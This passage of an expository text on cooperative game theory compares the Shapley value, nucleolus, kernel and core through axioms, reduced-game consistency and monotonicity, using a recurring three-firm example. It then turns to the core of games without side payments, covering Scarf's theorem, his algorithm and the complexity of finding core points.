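Additivity then requires player i to get the sum of d(S)/|S| over the coalitions S that contain i, which is the Shapley value, so no other rule can satisfy the axioms. The Shapley value satisfies them because the payments in each order add up to v(N), interchangeable players add the same amounts on average, and null players add nothing in any order. It is additive because what a player adds to a group in v + w is the sum of what that player adds in v and in w.

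The argument also works for someone who accepts the axioms only for superadditive games, although −42u_N is not superadditive. Adding 42u_N to the three-firm game with M = 48 gives a game with M = 90, which is the sum of three games, in each of which one pair earns its worth and the third firm adds nothing. The value of the game with M = 90 is (25, 30, 35), and subtracting each firm's share of 42u_N, which is 14, leaves (11, 16, 21).

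Without symmetry, the dividends can go to the members in unequal shares. Ehud Kalai and Dov Samet characterized such *weighted* values in 1987. Ertemel (2026), in *Recovering Weighted Shapley Values from Position Preferences*, shows that the ratio between the shares of two members who both receive something must not depend on who else is in the coalition. Suppose firm 1 has two owners and therefore counts double. With M = 48 it gets 12⅓, while firms 2 and 3 get 16⅙ and 19½. Doubling its weight gains firm 1 only 1⅓, because the larger weight also gives it half of the negative dividend.

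### The objection to additivity

Shapley's original list had three axioms, because he combined efficiency and the null player property. In their 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions*, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa objected that additivity was "not nearly so innocent as the other two". People who play two games at once may not play them as if they were separate, they argued, so there is no reason why the combined game should be worth the sum of the two. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), which criticizes the use of the value to explain statistical models, quotes the phrase by way of a later textbook.

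This can happen with the nucleolus. Suppose the three firms, with M = 48, take on a second contract that pays 32 and needs all of them. If they divide the two amounts separately, the nucleolus gives firm 1 6 from the first and 10⅔ from the second, or 16⅔ in total. If they divide the 80 in one negotiation, it gives firm 1 20. With 48 to share, the pairs have the least to lose by leaving, but with 80, firm 1 alone has as little to lose as firms 2 and 3 together, so its bargaining position improves. The Shapley value gives firm 1 21⅔ either way. Anyone who thinks that threats determine payoffs will see this as a flaw, because the Shapley value doesn't reflect the change in firm 1's bargaining position.

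But the other three axioms exclude very little. The nucleolus satisfies them in superadditive games, and so do much stranger rules. *How outside options are incorporated into payoff distributions* (2026) constructs one from the Shapley value itself:

gᵢ = φᵢ² + φᵢ(1 − h/v(N)), where h is the sum of the squares of all the players' values.

In the three-firm game with M = 48, this rule makes firm 1 pay about 55 and gives firm 3 about 104. Its division also changes if the firms count in cents instead of dollars. A defender of the Shapley value needs some principle that connects one game with another, but it does not have to be additivity.

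One defence of additivity is to require it for fewer games. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, proved that it is enough to apply the axioms to a game's own subgames, in which only some of the players can earn anything, and to the games obtained by adding and subtracting these. This works because sums and differences of subgames produce each coalition's unanimity game multiplied by its dividend. For example, the subgame in which only firms 1 and 2 are active is the unanimity game of that pair multiplied by 20. Neyman's result answers the complaint that adding unrelated games is meaningless, but the nucleolus example still counts against the axiom if one thinks that parts of a single negotiation affect one another.

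Alvin Roth offered a deeper defence in 1977, which Ertemel sets out. He asked what a position in a game is worth to somebody who might have to occupy it. Suppose this person does not mind whether a coin toss decides which of two games to play, or whether they play for certain a game in which every worth is the average of the two. Expected utility theory values the coin toss at the average of the two positions' values, so

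θ((v + w)/2) = θ(v)/2 + θ(w)/2,

where θ is the value of the position. If w is the game where nobody can earn anything, this gives θ(v/2) = θ(v)/2. Doubling both sides of the first equation then gives θ(v + w) = θ(v) + θ(w), which is additivity. Roth's second assumption was that being one of r indispensable partners is worth the same as a 1/r chance of getting the whole amount alone.

This makes additivity an attitude to risk. Ertemel notes that expected utility theory doesn't imply the indifference, because it doesn't determine the value of the averaged game. Someone who expects the players to settle at the nucleolus would not be indifferent, because a coin toss between the firms' two contracts gives firm 1 an average of 8⅓, while the averaged game, whose worths are half those of the game with M = 80, gives it 10. Roth's argument therefore persuades only those who do not already have a different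 theory of how the game will end.

### Young's theorem: only contributions count

Peyton Young (1985), in *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games*, replaced the additivity and null player axioms with *strong monotonicity*, which requires that a player's payoff not fall if the game changes so that the player's contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same. The Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule with this property. The result still holds if strong monotonicity is weakened to *marginality*, which requires a player's payoff to be the same in two games whenever the player adds the same amount to each coalition in one game as in the other.

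Pintér (2008), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, proves the theorem by moving through a chain of games until the players are interchangeable. When M = 48, his method gives firm 2's payoff in two moves. Single firms earn 0 throughout.

| Game | 12 | 13 | 23 | 123 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 30 | 40 | 48 |
| Second | 20 | 40 | 40 | 58 |
| Third | 40 | 40 | 40 | 78 |

Firm 2 adds the same amounts in the original game and the second game: 20 to firm 1, 40 to firm 3 and 18 to the two together. Firm 3 adds the same amounts in the second game and the third: 40 to either of the other firms and 38 to the two together. The firms are interchangeable in the third game, so each gets 26. By marginality, firm 3 also gets 26 in the second game. That leaves 32 for firms 1 and 2, which are interchangeable in that game, so each gets 16. By marginality, firm 2 also gets 16 in the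 original game. A similar argument gives firm 1 a payoff of 11, and firm 3 gets the remaining 21.

Pintér also proved that the theorem holds if the axioms apply only to convex games. This needed a separate proof because an axiom that covers fewer games excludes fewer rules, and some characterizations of the value fail when the class of games is too small.

Young's axiom has a clearer moral appeal than additivity because it makes pay depend on contribution, but it also makes pay depend on nothing else. Suppose that firms 2 and 3 find a richer market, so that they can make 400 together and all three can make 408. Firm 1 still adds 20 to firm 2, 30 to firm 3 and 8 to both, so it still gets 11, even though the total is more than eight times larger. Basteck and Huettner (2023), in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, suggest caution about marginality when the worth of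 the grand coalition changes dramatically. They show that a weaker version, which applies only if that worth stays the same, is enough to characterize the Shapley value if two other conditions are added: the null player axiom and a rule that a coalition must not gain in total when its own worth falls and nothing else changes. Their result holds for any number of players except two.

### The potential

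In 1989 Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell found a way to derive all the players' values from one number per coalition. Let the *potential* P(S) be 0 for the empty set, and for every other S choose it so that the players' contributions to the potential add up to the worth:

Σ [P(S) − P(S∖i)] = v(S), summed over the members i of S.

Solving this equation for P(S) gives a recipe that starts with the smallest coalitions:

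P(S) = [v(S) + Σ P(S∖i)] / |S|.

In the three-firm game, a single firm has a potential of 0, and the pairs have potentials of 10, 15 and 20, half their worths. With M = 48, the potential of all three firms is (48 + 10 + 15 + 20)/3 = 31. Firm 1 adds 31 − 20 = 11 to the potential, firm 2 adds 31 − 15 = 16 and firm 3 adds 31 − 10 = 21. These contributions are the Shapley value. The same holds in every game, because the potential of a coalition S is the sum of d(T)/|T|, the dividend per member, over all coalitions T inside S. The players' marginal contributions to the potential therefore always add up to the worth of the full coalition, although their marginal contributions to the worth need not.

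The potential also shows that any two players affect each other's payoffs equally. If firm 3 left, firms 1 and 2 would split their 20 equally, so firm 3's presence raises firm 1's payoff from 10 to 11. If firm 1 left, firms 2 and 3 would split their 40 equally, so firm 1's presence raises firm 3's payoff from 20 to 21. The effect can be negative. Firms 1 and 2 each get 4 less than they would if the other were absent, because they compete to work with firm 3. Roger Myerson showed in 1980 that these equal effects, together with efficiency, determine the value. Hart and Mas-Colell used the potential to characterize the value through reduced games, and later designed a bargaining procedure that leads to it.

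### When the value is stable

None of these arguments involves a coalition's freedom to leave. With M = 48 the core is not empty, but the Shapley value is outside it, because firms 2 and 3 get a total of 37 and can make 40 on their own. With M = 42 the Shapley value is (9, 14, 19), the division at which firm 3 had a justified objection against firm 1.

Dividends show exactly when the value is in the core. Under the value, the members of S receive all the dividends of coalitions inside S, which add up to v(S), and their share of every other dividend:

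φ(S) = v(S) + Σ d(T) · |S ∩ T|/|T|, summed over the coalitions T not contained in S.

The value is in the core when this last sum is at least 0 for every S. For firms 2 and 3, the sum is half the dividends of the pairs 12 and 13, which is 10 + 15 = 25, plus two thirds of M − 90. With M = 48, the sum is 25 − 28 = −3. The conditions for the other two pairs are weaker, so the value enters the core when this sum reaches 0, at M = 52.5.

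| M | Shapley value | Nucleolus | Is the value in the core? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | (9, 14, 19) | (4, 14, 24) | The core is empty |
| 48 | (11, 16, 21) | (6, 16, 26) | No |
| 52.5 | (12.5, 17.5, 22.5) | (7.5, 17.5, 27.5) | Yes, on its edge |
| 80 | (21⅔, 26⅔, 31⅔) | (20, 25, 35) | Yes |

If no coalition of two or more players has a negative dividend, the sum is never negative and the Shapley value is in the core. In this game, that condition holds only when M is at least 90. Convexity is a weaker condition that also guarantees the value is in the core, and it holds from M = 70. Neither condition is necessary, because the value is also in the core when M is between 52.5 and 70.

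The Shapley value and the core differ most where competition is fierce. In the market with one left glove and two right gloves, the left-glove owner adds 1 unit unless they arrive first, and so gets 2/3. Each right-glove owner adds 1 only by arriving second, just after the left-glove owner, and so gets 1/6. The left-glove owner and either right-glove owner together get 5/6 but could make 1 on their own, so this division is outside the core, which gives everything to the left-glove owner.

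Unlike the core, the Shapley value changes little when one glove is added or removed. With 1,000 left gloves and 1,001 right gloves, it gives each right-glove owner about 0.486, while the core gives nothing. With 1,000 of each it gives 0.5, and with 999 right gloves it gives about 0.514, while the core gives 1. An arbitrator might prefer the Shapley values because the two sides are almost equally necessary. But anyone using them as a forecast would have to explain why a left-glove owner who pays 0.486 for a right glove wouldn't switch to someone who offers one for less.

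Basteck and Huettner argue that the value protects against a different danger, in which a group stays in the agreement but rearranges what its members can do to get a larger share. Suppose firm 2 owns a van that earns 6 for any group that includes the firm. Firm 2 can then make 6 alone and 26 with firm 1, while the other worths, including M = 48, are as before. The core contains only the division (8, 18, 22), which is also the nucleolus. Now firm 2 makes firm 3 a joint owner, so that neither can use the van without the other. This restores the original three-firm game, whose nucleolus is (6, 16, 26). Firms 2 and 3 have raised their total from 40 to 42, although together they produce no more than before, and firm 3 can compensate firm 2 for its loss. The same change moves the Shapley value from (11, 19, 18) to (11, 16, 21), which leaves the pair's total at 37.

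The protection covers only rearrangements that don't change what outsiders add. In Basteck and Huettner's example of three advertising services, the managers of email and search raise their combined value by 2 by also changing how much email gains from working with display ads. With three or more players, equal division is the only efficient and symmetric rule that prevents this as well, but it pays a player who adds nothing as much as everyone else.

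## Which axioms the solutions share and where they conflict

With M = 48, the nucleolus gives the three firms (6, 16, 26) and the Shapley value (11, 16, 21). The definitions alone don't show which division is better, since it is reasonable to want both a small largest complaint and pay that follows contribution. Game theorists have therefore looked for short lists of axioms that only one solution satisfies. Comparing the lists shows what a person gives up by choosing one solution over another.

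The four axioms of the Shapley value apply to games with a fixed set of players. Another axiom, *consistency*, connects a game with the smaller games that remain after some players leave with their payoffs. Suppose the firms agree on (6, 16, 26) and firm 3 leaves with its 26. Firms 1 and 2 then use the same solution to divide the remaining 22. If they get 6 and 16 again, neither has a reason to reopen the agreement. A solution is consistent if the remaining players get the same payoffs as before in every game, whichever players leave.

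### Two versions of the game that remains

To apply a solution to firms 1 and 2, we have to know what each could make without the other, which depends on the terms on which it can still work with firm 3. Davis and Maschler assumed that those who stay may hire any of those who left, at the pay the leavers had already agreed to. If x is the agreed division, the worth of a coalition S of some of the remaining players is

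v'(S) = max [v(S ∪ R) − x(R)],

where the maximum is over every group R of leavers, including the empty group. All the remaining players together have v(N) minus the leavers' pay. This is the *Davis-Maschler reduced game*. For two remaining players, the worths are the outside options that the kernel starts from. Firm 1 can keep 4 of the 30 it makes with firm 3, and firm 2 can keep 14 of its 40. Splitting the rest of their 22 equally gives (6, 16) again.

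In *Potential, Value, and Consistency*, Hart and Mas-Colell (1989) assumed instead that the leavers' pay depends on whom they work with. Let L be the set of leavers. In the *Hart-Mas-Colell reduced game*, the worth of S is v(S ∪ L) minus what the solution itself would pay the leavers if S and L were the only players. If firms 1 and 3 are the only players, the Shapley value splits their 30 equally, so firm 1 is worth 15 in the reduced game. Similarly, firm 2 is worth 20. With M = 48, firm 3 leaves with 21, so firms 1 and 2 have 27 to share. This is 8 less than 15 + 20, so each firm gives up 4 and they get (11, 16), as before.

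Each solution fails the other's test. In the table, firm 3 leaves with its pay under the solution named, and the other two firms share what is left:

| Reduced game and solution | Firm 1 alone | Firm 2 alone | Together | New division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Maschler, nucleolus | 4 | 14 | 22 | (6, 16) |
| Davis-Maschler, Shapley value | 9 | 19 | 27 | (8.5, 18.5) |
| Hart-Mas-Colell, Shapley value | 15 | 20 | 27 | (11, 16) |
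| Hart-Mas-Colell, nucleolus | 15 | 20 | 22 | (8.5, 13.5) |

The Davis-Maschler game suits a consultant who charges everyone the same fee, while the Hart-Mas-Colell game suits a partner who renegotiates whenever the membership changes. Both games have the weakness that firms 1 and 2 each count on working with firm 3, which cannot work for both at once.

Driessen (1991), in *A Survey of Consistency Properties in Cooperative Game Theory*, describes a third reduced game, due to Sobolev, that avoids this weakness. One player leaves at a fixed wage, and the worth of S is a weighted average of what S makes with that player, after paying the wage, and what it makes without. The weight on working with the leaver is the share of the remaining players who belong to S, which can be read as the chance that the leaver joins S. If firm 3 leaves with its Shapley value of 21, firm 1 has an even chance of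 making 30 − 21 = 9 or nothing, so its worth is 4.5. Firm 2's is 9.5. Together they have 27, which is 13 more than the sum of their separate worths. The Shapley value splits the 13 equally, so they get 11 and 16, as in the original game. The Shapley value is therefore consistent with a fixed wage too, if a coalition cannot be sure of hiring the leaver.

### Which axioms single out which solution

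Characterizations by consistency start from two-player games. A solution is *standard for two players* if it gives each player what that player could make alone plus half of what remains. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that, among rules that give one payoff to each player in every game with side payments, only the Shapley value is both standard for two players and consistent under their definition of a reduced game.

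The three-firm game shows why. Suppose we know only that the rule is standard for two players. If firm 3 leaves, firms 1 and 2 have worths of 15 and 20 in the reduced game, so firm 1 must get 5 less than firm 2. If firm 2 leaves, firms 1 and 3 have worths of 10 and 20, so firm 1 must get 10 less than firm 3. With M = 48, only (11, 16, 21) has these differences. Once we know the payoffs in every three-player game, the same argument gives them for four players, and so on. *The Harsanyi Value* (Hart 1994) calls the condition on the differences "preservation of differences". It is another form of Myerson's rule that any two players affect each other's payoffs equally.

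Peleg proved in 1986 that the prekernel is the only solution, over all games with side payments, that has these five properties:

- It always contains at least one division.
- It is *covariant*: if we change the unit of payment, or add a fixed sum to a player's worth and to that of every coalition containing the player, the payoffs change accordingly.
- It treats interchangeable players equally.
- It is consistent with the Davis-Maschler game.
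- It has the converse property: if a division gives every pair of players a share that the solution accepts in their reduced game, the solution accepts the whole division.

The proof uses the Davis-Maschler reduced game, in which the excess of a coalition S is the largest excess of any coalition made up of S and any number of the removed players. Removing players therefore doesn't change the surplus of any remaining player over another, so a division is in the prekernel exactly when every pair's share is in the prekernel of that pair's reduced game. Any solution with the first three properties is standard for two players, so any solution with all five agrees with the prekernel on two-player games. Consistency and its converse extend this agreement to larger games.

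The core is consistent for a similar reason. If no coalition had a positive excess before some players left, none has one afterwards. Peleg also proved that on balanced games, those with a nonempty core, the core is the only solution with all four of the following properties. It is never empty, it gives no player less than they could make alone, it is consistent with the Davis-Maschler game, and it is superadditive. Superadditivity means that if the solution accepts one division in one game and another division in a second game, it accepts the sum of the divisions in the sum of the games.

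Sobolev (1975) proved that the prenucleolus is the only rule that chooses exactly one division in every game with side payments and is covariant, consistent with the Davis-Maschler reduced game and independent of the players' names. *The Prenucleolus and the Reduced Game Property* (Orshan, 1993) showed that equal treatment of interchangeable players can replace independence of names. Sobolev's theorem requires an infinite supply of potential players, even for a game with only three. If a solution may contain one or more divisions instead of exactly one, the prekernel also satisfies the axioms. *Reconfirming the Prenucleolus* (Orshan and Sudhölter, 2003) showed that the prenucleolus is then not even the only solution that satisfies the axioms and contains no smaller solution that does.

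Sobolev's theorem is about the prenucleolus because a reduced game may have no imputations. With M = 42, the nucleolus is (4, 14, 24). If firm 3 leaves with 24, firms 1 and 2 have 18 to divide. But firm 1 could keep 6 by hiring firm 3 for 24, and firm 2 could keep 16 the same way, so no division of the 18 satisfies both. The prenucleolus of the reduced game gives each firm 2 less than these amounts, which is again (4, 14). In 1995 Snijders gave a version of the theorem for the nucleolus, using a reduced game modified so that it always has imputations.

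Sobolev also proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that is covariant, independent of names and consistent with his own reduced game. His two theorems differ only in the reduced game. For someone who accepts the other axioms, choosing between the prenucleolus and the Shapley value therefore means deciding how the reduced game should treat players who leave, which consistency alone doesn't determine.

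The core depends less on the choice of reduced game. Dietzenbacher and Sudhölter (2020), in *Hart-Mas-Colell consistency and the core in convex games*, list characterizations of the core on balanced games with three different reduced games. The remaining players can cooperate with any of the players who left in the first, must cooperate with all of them in the second, and can cooperate with none in the third. They also proved that the core of a convex game satisfies a weaker form of Hart-Mas-Colell consistency, which considers only reduced games with one or two players. On convex games, the Shapley value and the core both satisfy this axiom, its converse and four others. The only other solutions that do are copies of the core shrunk towards the Shapley value, and the core and these copies without their boundaries.

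### When a group improves and a member loses

Young's 1985 paper on monotonic solutions also proves that no rule satisfies both *core selection* and *coalitional monotonicity* for games with five or more players. Core selection requires a rule to choose a core division whenever the core is not empty. Coalitional monotonicity requires that if the worth of one coalition rises and every other worth stays the same, no member of that coalition gets less. Without it, members may have a reason to prevent their own coalition from improving. Housman and Clark (1998), in *Core and monotonic allocation methods*, proved the same for games with four players.

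Young's proof uses two games that each have only one core division, so a core rule must choose it. A coalition's worth rises from the first game to the second, but one of its members gets less. A short proof of the same conflict starts from a four-player game in *Monotonic core solutions* (Arin, 2010). Players 1 and 2 each own a left glove, players 3 and 4 each own a right glove, and a pair sells for 12. In every core division, both left-glove owners get the same amount t, and both right-glove owners get 12 − t.

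Suppose that players 2, 3 and 4 can now make 24 together, and nothing else changes. In the core these three must get all 24, so player 1 gets nothing. Player 1 can still make 12 with either right-glove owner, so players 3 and 4 must get at least 12 each. The only core division is (0, 0, 12, 12). Player 2 belongs to the group that can now make more, so a monotonic rule can't lower player 2's payoff. That payoff is now 0, so it was also 0 before the change, which means t was 0.

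If we start again and let players 1, 2 and 4 make 24 instead, the same reasoning shows that the only core division is (12, 12, 0, 0). Player 4 gets nothing, so a monotonic rule must have given player 4 nothing before, which means t was 12. But t cannot be both 0 and 12, so no core rule is monotonic. The result extends to larger games by adding players who contribute nothing, because the core always gives them nothing.

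The nucleolus and the Shapley value both initially give each player 6. Then a new venture lets players 2, 3 and 4 make 24 without player 1. The nucleolus moves to (0, 0, 12, 12), which keeps the group together, but player 2 loses 6 and would do better to sabotage the venture. The Shapley value moves to (3, 7, 7, 7), so players 2, 3 and 4 all gain, but they receive only 21 in total and would do better to leave.

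Letting a rule return several divisions does not remove the conflict between core selection and coalitional monotonicity. In *Coalitionally Monotonic Set-solutions for Cooperative TU Games*, Izquierdo and Rafels require that, when a coalition's worth rises, for every division the rule chose before, it chooses one afterwards in which no member of that coalition gets less. They prove that no non-empty selection from the core satisfies this with four or more players. Their proof uses markets whose cores stay fairly large. For example, suppose that players 1 and 3 can make 10, as can players 2 and 4, while players 1 and 4 can make 8, as can players 2 and 3. All four together can make 20. If players 1, 2 and 3 become able to make 20, every core division gives player 4 nothing, so player 2 must get at least 10 and player 1 at least 8, which leaves player 3 at most 2. Improving each of the other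 three trios in turn limits a different player to 2. The requirement therefore means that the four players could have had at most 8 in total before any improvement, but they must share 20.

Izquierdo and Rafels also prove that no selection from the bargaining set is monotonic for four or more players, which rules out the kernel. The table shows which of the properties discussed so far each solution has. The last two rows use Izquierdo and Rafels's definition for the core and the prekernel and cover only games with a nonempty core.

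| Property | Core | Prekernel | Prenucleolus | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never empty | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Always a single division | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Interchangeable players get the same | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody gets less than alone, in any game | Yes | No | No | No |
| Divisions add up when games do | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Stays within a non-empty core | Yes | No | Yes | No |
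| Davis-Maschler consistency | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hart-Mas-Colell consistency | Weaker form, convex games | No | No | Yes |
| No member loses when one coalition improves | No | No | No | Yes |
| Nobody loses when only v(N) rises | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Some entries marked "No" matter less than others. In superadditive games, all four solutions give each player at least what they could make alone. Iñarra and colleagues point out that on balanced games, the axioms of the core and the nucleolus differ only in whether they require a single division.

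The conflict between monotonicity and the core is harder to dismiss. Izquierdo and Rafels quote Maschler's advice that anyone who considers monotonicity essential, for instance because it "provides incentives", should sometimes discard the core and should not recommend the nucleolus. This advice fits an employer or a public authority that sets pay and can prevent groups from leaving. It is less suited to independent firms that can sign with anyone, because a division outside the core may not last long enough to give anybody an incentive. Since the theorem rules out having both properties, the choice between them depends on whether the greater danger is that players leave or that they hold back.

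### Where the two properties are compatible

The conflict disappears in games with a core if the rule only has to ensure that no player loses when the worth of the grand coalition rises and all other worths stay the same. Adding an equal share of the increase to every payoff, as the per-capita nucleolus does, turns one core division into another. *Aggregate monotonic stable single-valued solutions for cooperative games* (2012) shows that a rule can satisfy this requirement, core selection and symmetry while also giving no player less than they could make alone, and giving players who add only their own worth exactly that worth.

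Arin proposed a requirement between the two: a rule should be monotonic except where the core makes this impossible. The per-capita nucleolus fails this test. In his six-player example, nobody can make anything without player 1, any five players including player 1 make 4, and all six make 10. The per-capita nucleolus gives 5 to player 1 and 1 to each of the others. If players 1 to 5 become able to make 8 and all six can make 12, player 1 gets only about 4.1, although giving player 1 all 12 would be in the core. Arin left open whether any core rule passes the test in all balanced games.

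Some classes of games have core rules that are coalitionally monotonic. Housman and Clark found infinitely many for three-player games. Such rules also exist for games with a nonempty core in which some player is indispensable, as in Arin's example. If the same player is always indispensable, the simplest of these rules gives that player everything, which is unattractive. *Coalitional games* (2012) characterizes a monotonic core rule for this class.

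The Shapley value is coalitionally monotonic in every game, and in convex games it also lies in the core. Other core rules can fail to be monotonic even in convex games. Hokari showed in 2000 that in convex games with four or more players, the nucleolus can reduce a player's payoff when only the total to be shared has grown.

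## Games without side payments: when the core exists

The core theorems so far compare a coalition's worth with the total its members receive. Without side payments, a coalition S has a set V(S) of payoff lists instead of a single worth, but it can still block. The *core* is then the set of payoff lists in V(N) that no coalition can block.

### When one member gains and another does not

A coalition blocks an outcome only if every member gains. A weaker requirement would be that some members gain and none lose. With side payments the two requirements are equivalent, because a member who gains can share the gain with the others. Without side payments they can differ.

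In the market with one left glove and two right gloves, suppose the law splits the price of a pair equally between its two sellers and forbids any other payment. The left-glove owner and one right-glove owner get ½ each, and the other right-glove owner gets nothing. The excluded owner can no longer undercut, because the left-glove owner would get the same ½ from either partner and has no reason to switch. The core therefore contains both possible sales. If a coalition could block whenever one member gained and none lost, the excluded owner and the left-glove owner could block either sale, and the core would be empty.

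Martínez Mori and Toriello (2026), in *Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities*, note that under the standard definition of the core, a coalition can block an outcome only if every member gains. Many theorists assume *non-levelness*, meaning that the edge of V(S) has no horizontal or vertical stretches. A member who gains can then always give up a little to raise the others, so it makes no difference whether every member must gain or only one must gain and none lose. Bhattacharya (2022), in *A look back at the core of games in characteristic function form*, objects that this assumption brings back some of the transferability these games are supposed to lack. It also excludes matching problems such as Ann and Ben's flat, where V(S) is a rectangle.

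### A cycle of three players

Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Complexity of Determining Nonemptiness of the Core*, give a small game with an empty core. Players x, y and z get 0 alone, and each pair can reach one payoff list:

| Pair | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| xy | 2 | 1 | |
| yz | | 2 | 1 |
| xz | 1 | | 2 |

If the three players together can do no more than let one pair form, the possible outcomes are (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 2). Players y and z block the first because y's payoff would rise from 1 to 2 and z's from 0 to 1. Similarly, x and z block the second, and x and y block the third.

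Now suppose that all three players together can also reach (1, 1, 1). In each pair, one member cannot get more than 1: y in xy, z in yz and x in xz. No pair can block (1, 1, 1), so it is in the core. Under the weaker requirement, it would not be in the core, because x and y could raise x to 2 while y kept 1.

In 1967 Herbert Scarf found a general condition that, in this game, requires the grand coalition to be able to reach this payoff list. A game without side payments is *balanced* if, for every balanced family of coalitions, the grand coalition can reach any payoff list that every coalition in the family can reach for its own members. The three pairs form a balanced family. The pair xy can give x up to 2 but xz can give x only 1, so a list that both can reach gives x at most 1. The same limit applies to y and z, so the grand coalition must be able to reach (1, 1, 1). The other balanced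 families require only outcomes that the players can already reach by splitting into separate groups.

Scarf proved that every balanced game has a non-empty core. For games with side payments, his condition is the same as the Bondareva-Shapley condition. But side payments can make the condition harder to meet. If the pairs in the cycle could share their total of 3 freely, x and y would leave (1, 1, 1) for 1.5 each, and the core would be empty unless all three together could make at least 4.5.

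### Scarf's algorithm

In the first part of the proof, Scarf showed that every game has a payoff list that no coalition can block and that every coalition in some balanced family can reach. Bludov and Musin (2025), in *On Scarf's Theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games*, call the set of such lists the *fractional core*. In the cycle, this set contains (1, 1, 1) even if the three players cannot reach that list together. The second part is that in a balanced game the grand coalition can also reach these lists, so they are in the core.

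For the first part, Scarf assumed that each coalition has finitely many options, where an option is a coalition together with one payoff list it can reach. *Scarf's algorithm and stable marriages* (Faenza, He and Sethuraman, 2023) describes the procedure, which keeps two sets of options, each with as many options as there are players.

- The options in the first set can fill everyone's time. They have weights of 0 or more, and each player's weights add up to 1.
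- The options in the second set fix a payoff for each player, namely the lowest that the player gets in any of them. No option in the game gives all its members more than these payoffs.

The sets start with all but one option in common. In each round, the option that is only in the second set enters the first and replaces another there. The option it replaces then also leaves the second set, and a new one takes its place. When the two sets are the same, the payoffs are in the fractional core. The cycle takes three rounds:

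| After round | First set, with weights | Second set | Payoffs of x, y, z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | x alone 1, y alone 1, z alone 1 | yz, y alone, z alone | no limit, 0, 0 |
| 1 | x alone 1, yz 1, z alone 0 | yz, xz, z alone | 1, 2, 0 |
| 2 | x alone 1, yz 1, xz 0 | yz, xz, xy | 1, 1, 1 |
| 3 | xy ½, yz ½, xz ½ | yz, xz, xy | 1, 1, 1 |

At the start, x has no limit because none of the options in the second set includes x. In round 1, either y alone or z alone could leave the first set, and in the table, y leaves. Slightly changing the numbers breaks such ties. Every step then has only one way forward and one way back, so the procedure never revisits a position. Since there are finitely many positions, it must stop.

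If coalitions have infinitely many options, Scarf's proof approximates each set of options by longer and longer finite lists and takes the limit. Van der Heyden's *A Path Following Procedure for Finding a Point in the Core* later gave a procedure that works with the original sets.

There is also a geometric proof, first given by Shapley (1972) in *On Balanced Games Without Side Payments* and shortened by Shapley and Vohra (1991) in *On Kakutani's fixed point theorem, the K-K-M-S theorem and the core*. Both versions start from payoffs lower than anyone could get alone and raise them in fixed proportions until no coalition can block them. A fixed-point theorem shows that, for some choice of proportions, the coalitions that can still achieve the resulting payoffs for their members form a balanced family.

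### How hard it is to find a core point

Scarf's procedure always stops, but Faenza and colleagues point to examples where the number of steps grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Other methods are unlikely to be fast in every case, because Kintali, Poplawski and colleagues (2009) proved in *Reducibility Among Fractional Stability Problems* that finding a core point of a balanced game is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems in which a solution must exist because a path that starts somewhere must also end somewhere, though the path may be very long. Finding a core point is as hard as any problem in this class, including finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no single player gains by deviating. Kintali and colleagues showed that good approximations are also hard to find. With side payments, linear programming finds a core point quickly once the worths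 are listed.

Conitzer and Sandholm showed that deciding whether a core exists is NP-complete, with or without side payments, when the description of a game lists only the coalitions that create new gains. The hard part is working out what all the players can achieve together by splitting into the listed groups. If the description also lists the grand coalition's options, the problem becomes easy. Without side payments, one checks each option to see whether any listed coalition blocks it.

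### A condition that is also necessary

A game can have a core without being balanced. In 1970 Louis Billera gave an example with three players. Players 1 and 2 can share 2 between them. All three together can give player 1 at most 1, player 2 at most 1 and player 3 nothing. Every other coalition can give its members only 0. The payoffs (1, 1, 0) are in the core, because players 1 and 2 cannot both get more than 1. But the game is not balanced, because the coalitions {1, 2} and {3} form a balanced family that can reach (2, 0, 0), and the grand coalition cannot.

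Billera generalized Scarf's condition by letting a coalition's members count unequally when the weights are added up. If every coalition can trade its members' payoffs at fixed rates, the core is non-empty exactly when some choice of these member weights makes the game balanced. In his example, however, no choice works. If players 1 and 2 count equally in their pair, (2, 0, 0) causes the same problem as before. If player 1 counts for more, player 2 must make up the difference alone, but all the coalitions involved can still reach (2, 0, 0) because player 2 gets 0 in it. If player 2 counts for more, (0, 2, 0) causes the problem.

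Predtetchinski and Herings (2004), in *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Non-emptiness of the Core*, solved this by letting the member weights depend on the payoff list. When player 1 gets more than player 2, player 2 has the larger weight in their pair. Player 1 must then make up the difference in weight in a coalition without player 2, where player 1 gets at most 0. Since player 2 gets less than player 1 and player 3 gets at most 0, the grand coalition can reach the list. Predtetchinski and Herings proved that a game has a non-empty core exactly when some weighting rule of this kind, without jumps, makes it balanced.

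In 1987, Hans Keiding and Lars Thorlund-Petersen published a condition that is also necessary and sufficient, but it requires constructing a second game and approximating it by a sequence of others. The 2004 condition applies to the original game, but it does not make the core easier to find, because the proof that a suitable rule exists builds the rule from a payoff list already known to be in the core.

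### Extending the theorem

The linear programming proof of the Bondareva-Shapley theorem gives payoffs and weights such that every coalition with a positive weight gets exactly its worth. Scarf's algorithm gives a similar result in the cycle, where each pair has a weight of one half and can just reach (1, 1, 1). Bludov (2026), in *Linear Duality and Its Nonlinear Extension via Topological Covering Theorems*, proved a theorem that covers both. The boundaries of a system of linear inequalities can bend, as long as the bends do not grow too fast far from the origin, and there is still a point that satisfies all the inequalities, with positive weights only on those that hold with equality. Without bending, this gives linear duality, and with suitable bends it gives Scarf's theorem.

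Bludov and Musin instead replace coalitions with "firms", each of which uses a mixture of resources and can reach certain payoffs. A firm's actions can affect people outside it, so the model can include threats. The fractional core can be empty in this model. In their example, two friends go hiking, and the payoff is a single number, the height they reach. One friend cannot climb above 0, so using both friends' time limits the height to 0, but the other friend can reach 1,000 alone. Balanced games of this kind have a nonempty core if they also meet a topological condition, which every ordinary game with two or more players meets.

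### Trade, public goods and marriage

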